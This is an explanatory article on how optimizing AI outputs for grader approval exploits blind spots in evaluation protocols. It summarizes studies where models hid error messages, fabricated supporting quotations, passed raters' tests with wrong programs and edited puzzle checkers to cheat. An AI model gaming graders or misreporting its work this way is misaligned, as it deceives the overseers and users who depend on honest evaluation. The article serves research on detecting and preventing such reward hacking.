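# How AI outputs trained for approval exploit particular grading setups

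## What is an evaluation protocol, and what are its blind spots?

An evaluation protocol is everything that determines how a grader judges an AI system's output: who grades, what they see, how long they have, which checks they run, which instructions they follow and what scale they use. Protocols matter because developers train on the grades. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so a person (a rater) or another model (a model grader) judges examples. Training then makes the kinds of output that earned high grades more common. A blind spot is a kind of error that graders using a given protocol usually accept as correct. An exploit is a feature of an output that raises its grade without making the output better.

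OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about a joint project with DeepMind, describes an early example. A robot was trained to grasp an object, and raters compared two video clips at a time and picked the better one. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. On a flat picture, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth. A second camera at the side would also have exposed the trick. DeepMind (2020) later cited the case as one of inaccurate human feedback, which is right, although the raters reported what the picture showed them.

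### The parts of a protocol

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the research paper from the same project, includes its full instructions to raters, so its protocol is easy to examine. The raters were contractors who compared clips of simulated robots and of Atari games. A contractor read a description of one or two sentences, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and chose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds on average to respond. The instructions told them to judge only what they saw in the clip.

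The information shown to the rater can leave a blind spot. The standard versions of these robot tasks penalize large torques, meaning violent use of the joints. Nobody can see torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty, and a gait that would wreck a real machine could then earn the same grade as a gentle one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a software example in which an assistant tries to install graphics drivers, fails, and redirects the error message to a place where the user never sees it. If the rater interprets a log without errors optimistically, the assistant gets a better grade for hiding the failure than for showing it.

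Instructions can also leave things out. For the robot Cheetah, Christiano and colleagues asked only that it move to the right as fast as possible, so a robot that tumbled along at speed would have met the instructions. Instructions can also fix a protocol. For the four-legged Ant, raters were told to put standing upright first, and the robot then learned better from human ratings than from automatic ratings computed from the task's own reward.

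Graders also have weaknesses of their own. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a text sounded and found that assertiveness skewed how raters marked errors. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Such raters can miss a false claim when it is stated confidently. Too little time and too few checks cause more obvious failures. A rater with three minutes for a long passage will miss a misquotation near its end, and a programmer who tries two small inputs will accept a program that breaks on large ones.

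The answer scale can reward guessing even when the grader makes no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for the newer model.

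### How grades become a training signal

Raters are too slow to grade everything a model produces in training, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Three processes run at the same time: reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) adjusts a simulated robot toward behavior that the reward model scores highly, a rater compares pairs of clips of that behavior, and the reward model updates its predictions based on the rater's choices. Teaching the robot to do a backflip this way took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a rater's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chatbot developers apply it to text.

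The reward model gives each clip a number, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

so equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip even on easy comparisons. That assumption covers carelessness. It does not cover the robot hand, where every attentive rater would err in the same direction, and where collecting more ratings would only confirm the error.

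A developer can also use a reward model without further training the system it scores. In best-of-n sampling, the system produces n answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is a form of optimization, and sometimes a strong one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web. Researchers measure the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly. The best of 64 comes to about 3.2 units, and reaching 10 takes some 60,000 samples. Below, an "optimized output" is one that comes from either training or selection.

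Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This applies to a reward model's score, which tracks quality reasonably well on ordinary outputs. Optimization favors the outputs that score highest, including some whose scores don't reflect their quality. In OpenAI's work on summarization, reinforcement learning could usually reach a divergence of about 10 from the starting model before the true objective began to fall. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the model gets better at earning a high score even on new examples, but the higher scores no longer mean better outputs.

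### Correctness, verdict and reward

Loose talk about "reward" tends to confuse three quantities. True correctness is whether the output is in fact right, for example whether the hand holds the object. The human verdict is what a rater concludes under the protocol. The proxy reward is the number that training raises, usually a reward model's prediction of the verdict. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction in its test of whether training for approval misleads human raters. Nobody has direct access to true correctness, so researchers use a gold label, the best verdict available, for instance from a full suite of software tests or from experts without a time limit. Where a model grader replaces the rater entirely, its grade can serve as the proxy reward, with no human verdict involved.

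The gap between reward and verdict and the gap between verdict and truth need different remedies. More ratings help with the first gap, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger reward model standing in for the raters. The achievable gain, as scored by the larger model, grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

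These experiments can't measure the gap between the rater's verdict and the truth, because they define the stand-in's verdict as the truth. Lang and colleagues study that gap directly. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors whatever behavior looks best to the rater, given what the rater sees and believes. More clips from the same camera would therefore have trained the reward model to score the hovering hand as a good grasp with greater precision.

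The false positive rate measures how often wrong work gets through. If a model produces 100 wrong answers and raters accept 30 of them, the rate is 30%. The correct answers do not enter into it. Approval, the share of all answers that raters accept, mixes the two kinds together, and that makes it treacherous as a sign of progress. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, half of them correct, and raters accept 90% of the correct ones. After training, approval has risen from 60% to 75%. Two quite different histories fit that rise:

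| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Approval | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| After: better work | 150 | 50 | 135 | 15 | 75% | 30% |
| After: better-looking work | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 75% | 60% |

Someone who sees only the approval column cannot tell the last two rows apart. A gold label for each answer can.

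Even the false positive rate needs care, because it can rise without any answer becoming more misleading. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers before training, 70 contain blunders that raters catch and 30 contain subtle errors that they miss. If training fixes 40 of the blunders and changes nothing else, raters still accept 30 wrong answers, but now out of 60, so the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

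OpenAI ran into the approval problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A small trial measured whether users liked the new version, and they did. The automatic evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but nobody was explicitly testing for flattery, and OpenAI launched the update. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this behavior, so the new reward signal may not have been the only cause.

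### Where misleading outputs come from

An output can mislead a grader even if no human or machine aimed to mislead. For example, a reviewer might approve a date-handling program that fails in leap years. The bug could have arisen in different ways.

A wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake. Kalai and colleagues show that a language model will make some errors even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Such errors have no particular relation to the grader, so only some are easy to catch.

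Someone may instead have told the model to plant the bug. A prompted deceiver is a model that has been told to argue for a wrong answer or hide an error, but has not been trained on how graders react. It has to rely on a general idea of what reviewers overlook, and that idea may be wrong.

The remaining possibility is that the bug survived training against a grader. Over many rounds, the grader gave low rewards to programs when it noticed their bugs, so those programs became rare. Programs still received full marks if it missed their bugs. This process leaves behind the kinds of bugs that the grader misses, without requiring any intention to deceive.

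The finished program may look identical in all three cases, but its history differs, and that history determines which errors to expect and who is likely to miss them. The history can also be mixed. For example, a false birthday may begin as an ordinary mistake and then persist because the scoring rewards a guess over "I don't know".

Results from studying models told to deceive may not carry over to models trained against real raters. This matters for research because prompting a model to deceive is quick and cheap, while training one against real raters is slow and expensive. A detector based on a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted bad behavior. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on a model after ordinary RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

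Results from one protocol may not carry over to another. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Model graders that compared the two answers side by side changed their preference in about 35% of cases. When the same models scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference flipped in only 9%. Separate scoring is not better for every purpose, though, because it can miss small but real differences in quality. But a researcher's estimate of how much these changes sway graders would have depended heavily on which protocol they used.

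## How does training find a weakness that nobody described to the model?

Training can find a grader's blind spot through selection alone, because errors that the grader misses persist and errors that it catches die out. The model doesn't need to know anything about the grader, just as bacteria don't need to understand antibiotics to become resistant to them. Which errors become common depends on how often the grader accepts each kind.

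### Three kinds of error

Suppose a model writes programs and raters review them in a hurry. Among the wrong programs, 70% have obvious faults, and raters accept 10% of those. Another 20% fail only on cases that nobody tests, and raters accept 60% of those. The remaining 10% are too long to check, and raters accept 90% of those. So raters accept 7 + 12 + 9 = 28 of every 100 wrong programs.

We can model training crudely by multiplying each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. Obvious faults, for example, drop from 70% to 7/28, or 25%.

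| | Obvious fault | Fails only on untested cases | Too long to check | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 10% | 60% | 90% | |
| Share before training | 70% | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Share after 1 round | 25% | 43% | 32% | 57% |
| Share after 2 rounds | 4% | 45% | 51% | 73% |
| Share after 10 rounds | 0% | 3% | 97% | 89% |

As in the earlier example of blunders and subtle errors, the false positive rate rises only because the mix of errors changes. A type of error gains share as long as raters accept it more often than the average wrong program, and that average keeps rising. Errors on untested cases more than double their share in two rounds, then shrink because the average has passed 60%, the rate at which raters accept them. Someone who examined the model after two rounds would find two exploits, but after ten rounds they would find almost only long programs.

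Real training methods work in a similar way. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likens the effect to natural selection. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with yes-or-no grades raises the acceptance rate above the starting model's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, notes that this proof holds for any yes-or-no grade. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

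The example leaves out correct programs, which training also makes more common. If raters accept 95% of them and half of all programs are correct at the start, two rounds of training raise the correct share to 85%. Wrong programs that raters accept fall from 14% of all output to 11%, even though the false positive rate climbs to 73%. On a harder task with the same raters and blind spots, where only 5% of programs are correct at the start, 77% are still wrong after two rounds, and accepted wrong programs grow from 27% of all output to 56%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that in an idealized version of training, the acceptance rate can never fall, but the share of exploits may grow, shrink or stay the same.

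Reweighting also can't produce a new kind of error, but real training can, because it changes the network that writes every output. Rewarding a trick on one problem can therefore make it appear on problems where it never had before. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator that includes this effect. For each programming problem, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. Each step multiplies these chances up or down, much as in the table, and adds a term for what the model picked up from other problems. They fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then used it to predict when exploits would make up half of a larger model's output under eight training setups not used in the fitting. The predictions were off by about 11%, compared with about 24% for estimates from five real runs of each setup.

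### Why random mistakes do less harm

If raters accepted every kind of wrong program 28% of the time, all three shares would shrink by the same factor and the mix would not change. For random mistakes like these, which favor no particular error, *Rate or Fate?* derives that training moves toward correct answers as long as the grader accepts them at a higher rate than wrong ones. Training moves more slowly when the two rates are close.

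The rule is less reassuring when the grader has blind spots. In the three-error example, the difference starts at 95 − 28 = 67 points, falls to 22 after two rounds, and approaches 5. Testing the raters before training would have given an accurate result, but training would soon have made it outdated.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both sorts of mistake. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was sound except for one deliberate defect. Moderate random mistakes mostly delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted any output that contained a particular word, the models learned to produce that word, even though nobody had told them about it.

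The consequences depended on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Since every output now earned full marks, the grades no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy leveled off at 64%, compared with 86% with a sound checker. With "python", the models wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its result, so accuracy fell to 0.6%.

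A low false positive rate at the start of training gave no protection, because training could make a rare trigger common. Ranking checkers by error rate could also mislead. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only limited the models' improvement, while a lopsided version with a lower error rate could make them collapse.

### When the grader sees only part of what happened

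Lang and colleagues give the most general account of what training selects for when a rater can't see everything. Every course of events has a true value, G. The rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the value expected under that belief, G_obs. A system's policy is its way of choosing actions. The policy's true performance, J, is the average of G over everything it might do, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. As mentioned earlier, standard RLHF favors the policy with the highest J_obs.

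The rater can err in either direction:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Deceptive inflation and overjustification are both defined by comparing a policy with a reference policy, without reference to intent. In deceptive inflation, the policy has more overestimation error on average and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the rater overrates it more. In overjustification, the policy has less underestimation error on average but a lower J, so it gives up real value to correct an unfairly low impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan the next step.

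Their theorem compares the policy with the best true performance (J) to the policy with the best apparent performance (J_obs), in cases where neither is best on both measures. The best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent performance minus true performance equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻, and this gap is wider for the best-looking policy because its J_obs is higher and its J is lower. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

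The theorem holds only if the same events always look the same to the rater. The rater must also choose between clips according to the reward-model formula given earlier, with expected value in place of true value, and must not know which policy produced them. If one policy is both truly best and best-looking, training may settle on it and do no harm. The theorem describes where perfect training would end up, not how far a real training run gets.

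The software assistant that hides its error messages shows how this works. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points, failure costs 5, and hiding a failure costs 1 more. A hidden failure leaves the same log as no attempt at all. Suppose that a rater who sees such a log thinks each explanation equally likely:

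| What happened after the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Visible failure | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt | 1 | −2 |

The rater scores a silent log at −2, the average of 1 for no hidden failure and −5 for a hidden one. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying openly is worth 3.5 points, and the rater sees it as worth 3.5. Trying with error messages suppressed is worth only 3 but looks worth 4.5, so training favors suppression. This is deceptive inflation, and training keeps favoring it until the rater is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

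More suspicious raters don't solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training then favors overjustification, where the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail because an open attempt looks better to the rater than a silent log.

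A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the other, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to determine how bad a hidden failure was. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), develops this approach, but so far only in theory.

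### Scores that rise while quality falls

Selection exploits a reward model's errors as readily as a human rater's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a large reward model in place of human raters to provide the "gold" score. It trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell.

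With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly further optimization undoes them. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β. The researchers found the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model started out better but overoptimized about as much.

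Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Some of the highest scores are high by luck, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in score, but under Gao and colleagues' simple model of noise, quality would still improve. They attribute the actual decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping.

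In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues later reproduced the curves with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They then trained five reward models on the same data and either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty where the models disagreed. Either method removed the decline in best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

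Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences. As described earlier, Aouad and colleagues have since linked the safe amount of optimization to the number of comparisons.

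Gao and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, treat the stand-in's labels as the truth, so their experiments don't capture labelers who choose outputs that only appear to be what they want. An ensemble is unlikely to help with such labelers, since five reward models trained on the same fooled labelers' choices would probably give similar scores.

### What it takes to adapt to a particular grader

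A model's errors come to fit one protocol's blind spots only if the grades come from that protocol or a good imitation of it. Raters' verdicts are usually used to train a reward model, which then grades the model's outputs, so the raters' blind spots carry over only if the reward model has learned them. The reward models of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so they could have passed on few of a rater's habits. If the reward comes from users' clicks or a written rubric, the model adapts to their weaknesses instead.

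The model must also come across the exploit. If one output in a thousand contains it, a set of 16 answers to a question has a 1.6% chance of including it, and a set of 64 has about a 6% chance. Deng and colleagues found that exploits took over sooner when the model wrote more answers per question. The outcome also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model as the grader and repeated training with ten different random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the grader accepted.

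Finally, the exploit must depend on something the model can vary, and it must reliably raise the score. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rewarded a trigger word only half the time, the models did not learn to use it. The damage rose with the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by how much higher outputs containing it scored than their rivals. Some checker errors are of little use to any model. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. A model would have to solve the problem almost completely to exploit that error.

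A model could also understand its grader, and might then find an exploit with far fewer samples. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for such a model.

### When honest improvement is easier

Training often doesn't find an available exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the puzzle and the program that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two that cheated, a small Qwen model, changed the target to match a sum it could do.

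A few examples of cheating changed this. The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after this preparation, but when reinforcement learning began, two that had not cheated before rose to cheating in 80–90% of their outputs. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same preparation, stayed near zero. The check was equally easy to fool throughout, so the difference came from what each model already tended to try.

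Training favors correct answers when they are already common and the grader accepts them at a higher rate than the best exploit. On the harder programming task above, correct programs start at 5% of output and overlong wrong ones at 9.5%. Raters accept 95% of the correct programs and 90% of the overlong wrong ones, so correct programs overtake the wrong ones, but only after about 12 rounds. If raters accepted 85% of correct programs, perhaps because those are hard to follow too, the correct programs would never catch up.

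The order of training problems matters for the same reason. Deng and colleagues found that going from easy problems to hard ones, a common practice, led to exploits sooner than many other orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems arrive together late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete only weakly with exploits. They used their simulator to pick four other orderings of the same problems. In real training runs with these orderings, exploits took nearly twice as long to take over as with four standard ones, and the models solved slightly more problems without exploits before that point.

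## What happened when people graded outputs trained for approval?

After a model was trained for approval, people grading its outputs accepted many more wrong ones than before, although the model was right about as often. Wen and colleagues ran this experiment, which took 150 hours of human grading, and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Other researchers later examined the code and found problems in the training that affect the results for reading questions far more than those for programming, so the two tasks should be judged separately.

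### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people who had answered without a time limit determined which answer counted as correct.

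For the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

Both starting models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had already been trained to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores on one of three proxy rewards, two for reading and one for programming.

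The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. Akbir Khan and colleagues collected those verdicts for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and told their judges to do their best, with no time limit. The general reading reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two models' answers.

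Nobody had a large enough collection of human verdicts on programs, so Wen and colleagues designed a reward that imitated their raters. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests for it, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The programming reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model could pass, and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Passing the full set of tests had a lower correlation with the raters' verdicts, 0.49.

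### The raters and their pay

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, graded the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the question, the passage, and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering graded the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

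The raters were fairly careful. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a training phase, for example by agreeing with every argument or submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining raters did not know which model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict on a reading answer paid $3 and any other verdict paid $1.50. For programs, the pay depended on confidence:

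| Verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted the payment scheme to discourage raters from answering "unsure", but it also rewarded them for overstating their confidence. A rater who thought a verdict was 60% likely to be right would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and only $3.20 by choosing 75%. The confidence labels are therefore a poor guide to how confident raters were, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating them as probabilities.

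Each comparison used 250 questions. The model was right both before and after training on 100 of them and wrong both times on another 100. On the other 50, training changed whether the model was right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the results to represent the full mix of questions. They computed the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both times, so each rate is based on about 100 questions.

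### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three comparisons, and correctness barely moved:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness (points) | little | −1.8 | little |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

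After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged its answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points. The changes in approval, correctness and error imply that accepted wrong answers grew by 9.3 points as a share of all answers, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

The reading comparison is useful in part because each question had only two possible answers. If the model was wrong both before and after training, it picked the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument for that answer changed. With two wrong programs for the same problem, the mistakes can differ too, and one program may be much closer to working than the other.

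The rates are somewhat noisy. Both reading comparisons used the same starting model, yet raters accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one and 46.7% in the other. But the increases after training are three to four times as large as that difference. Error rates also rose for most individual raters: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and nine of the ten programming raters. Because there were so few programming raters, the average increase in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

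Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. Raters then graded outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the proxy rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't make wrong outputs as convincing as training on the proxy rewards did.

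The control is more informative for programs than for reading. On the reading questions, the correctness reward didn't depend on the argument, so the model wasn't trained to persuade. Its arguments were mostly unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure", which counted as not approving, so the low false positive rate is unsurprising. On the programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

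### How wrong answers got past the raters

On the reading questions, the starting model already made up evidence, but badly. Some of its quotations were irrelevant or supported the other answer, and it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Raters noticed these problems. After training, the model argued for the same answer throughout, its quotations looked relevant, and the errors in its reasoning were harder to find.

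One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected toward open-access journals, which are free to read. The wrong answer was that publishers would have more money. The starting model supported it with loose reasoning about savings and subscriptions. The trained model produced quotations with named economists and large sums, including $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even real evidence of a gain to the national economy would not show that publishers gain. The rater approved the answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason.

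The trained model's wrong programs got past raters mainly by handling easy cases correctly. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but raters could easily find its error.

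Training had also removed mistakes that raters looked for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-ruble tickets and has to give change to people in a line. The starting model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were two, so it could crash near the front of the line. The rater spotted this just by reading the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no mistake that was as easy to spot, and it passed all five tests the rater wrote.

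The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branches and nested loops. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests, the check these programs were best at passing.

### Problems in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on this work, but when they reran its code, they found that the reading model had little chance of learning the right answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reproduced the basic result for the general reading reward, which rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

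The likely cause was that the training code cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and in 86–88% of cases they did not. Llama 2, the model being trained, could take in about 4,000 tokens, so the stories could have been cut much less.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Their scores could still depend on how convincing an argument sounded, and the model in training could learn to argue more convincingly even if it couldn't identify the right answer.

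Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward comparison, this time giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because this required reading much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, rather than choose first and argue afterward as in the original, and they used new instructions to tell the reward model which quotations matched the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

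This result reverses the original one for correctness, but the experiment changed several things at once. To separate them, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the missing and shortened stories. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story matters for learning the right answers. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing context, which is more than this run supports. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference too, but the researchers did not test those two separately.

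Their definition of reward hacking also misses some cases because it requires accuracy to fall. If a model guessed at random throughout training while its arguments became steadily more persuasive, its accuracy would stay at 50% and it would not meet the definition, yet raters would accept more and more of its wrong answers. Most of the harm in the original reading results was of this kind, since accuracy fell by only 1.8 points with the general reward.

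Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human grading. With the full story, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training, and nobody measured how many of those a hurried rater would accept. They also did not rerun the programming task or the task-specific reading reward, although they expect that reward to have the same problems.

Chandna and colleagues checked how much of each programming problem the model could see. The training code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which cut off the end of roughly 30% of them (about 35% in their summary). The model's programs could also be no longer than 384 tokens, and the researchers suggest this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for raters to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if the cuts to the problem descriptions explained most of the programming result.

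### The reply

In a reply published with the original December 2025 post, Wen and colleagues defended the missing context as part of the design. They argued that a person with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates realistic supervision. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens its inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

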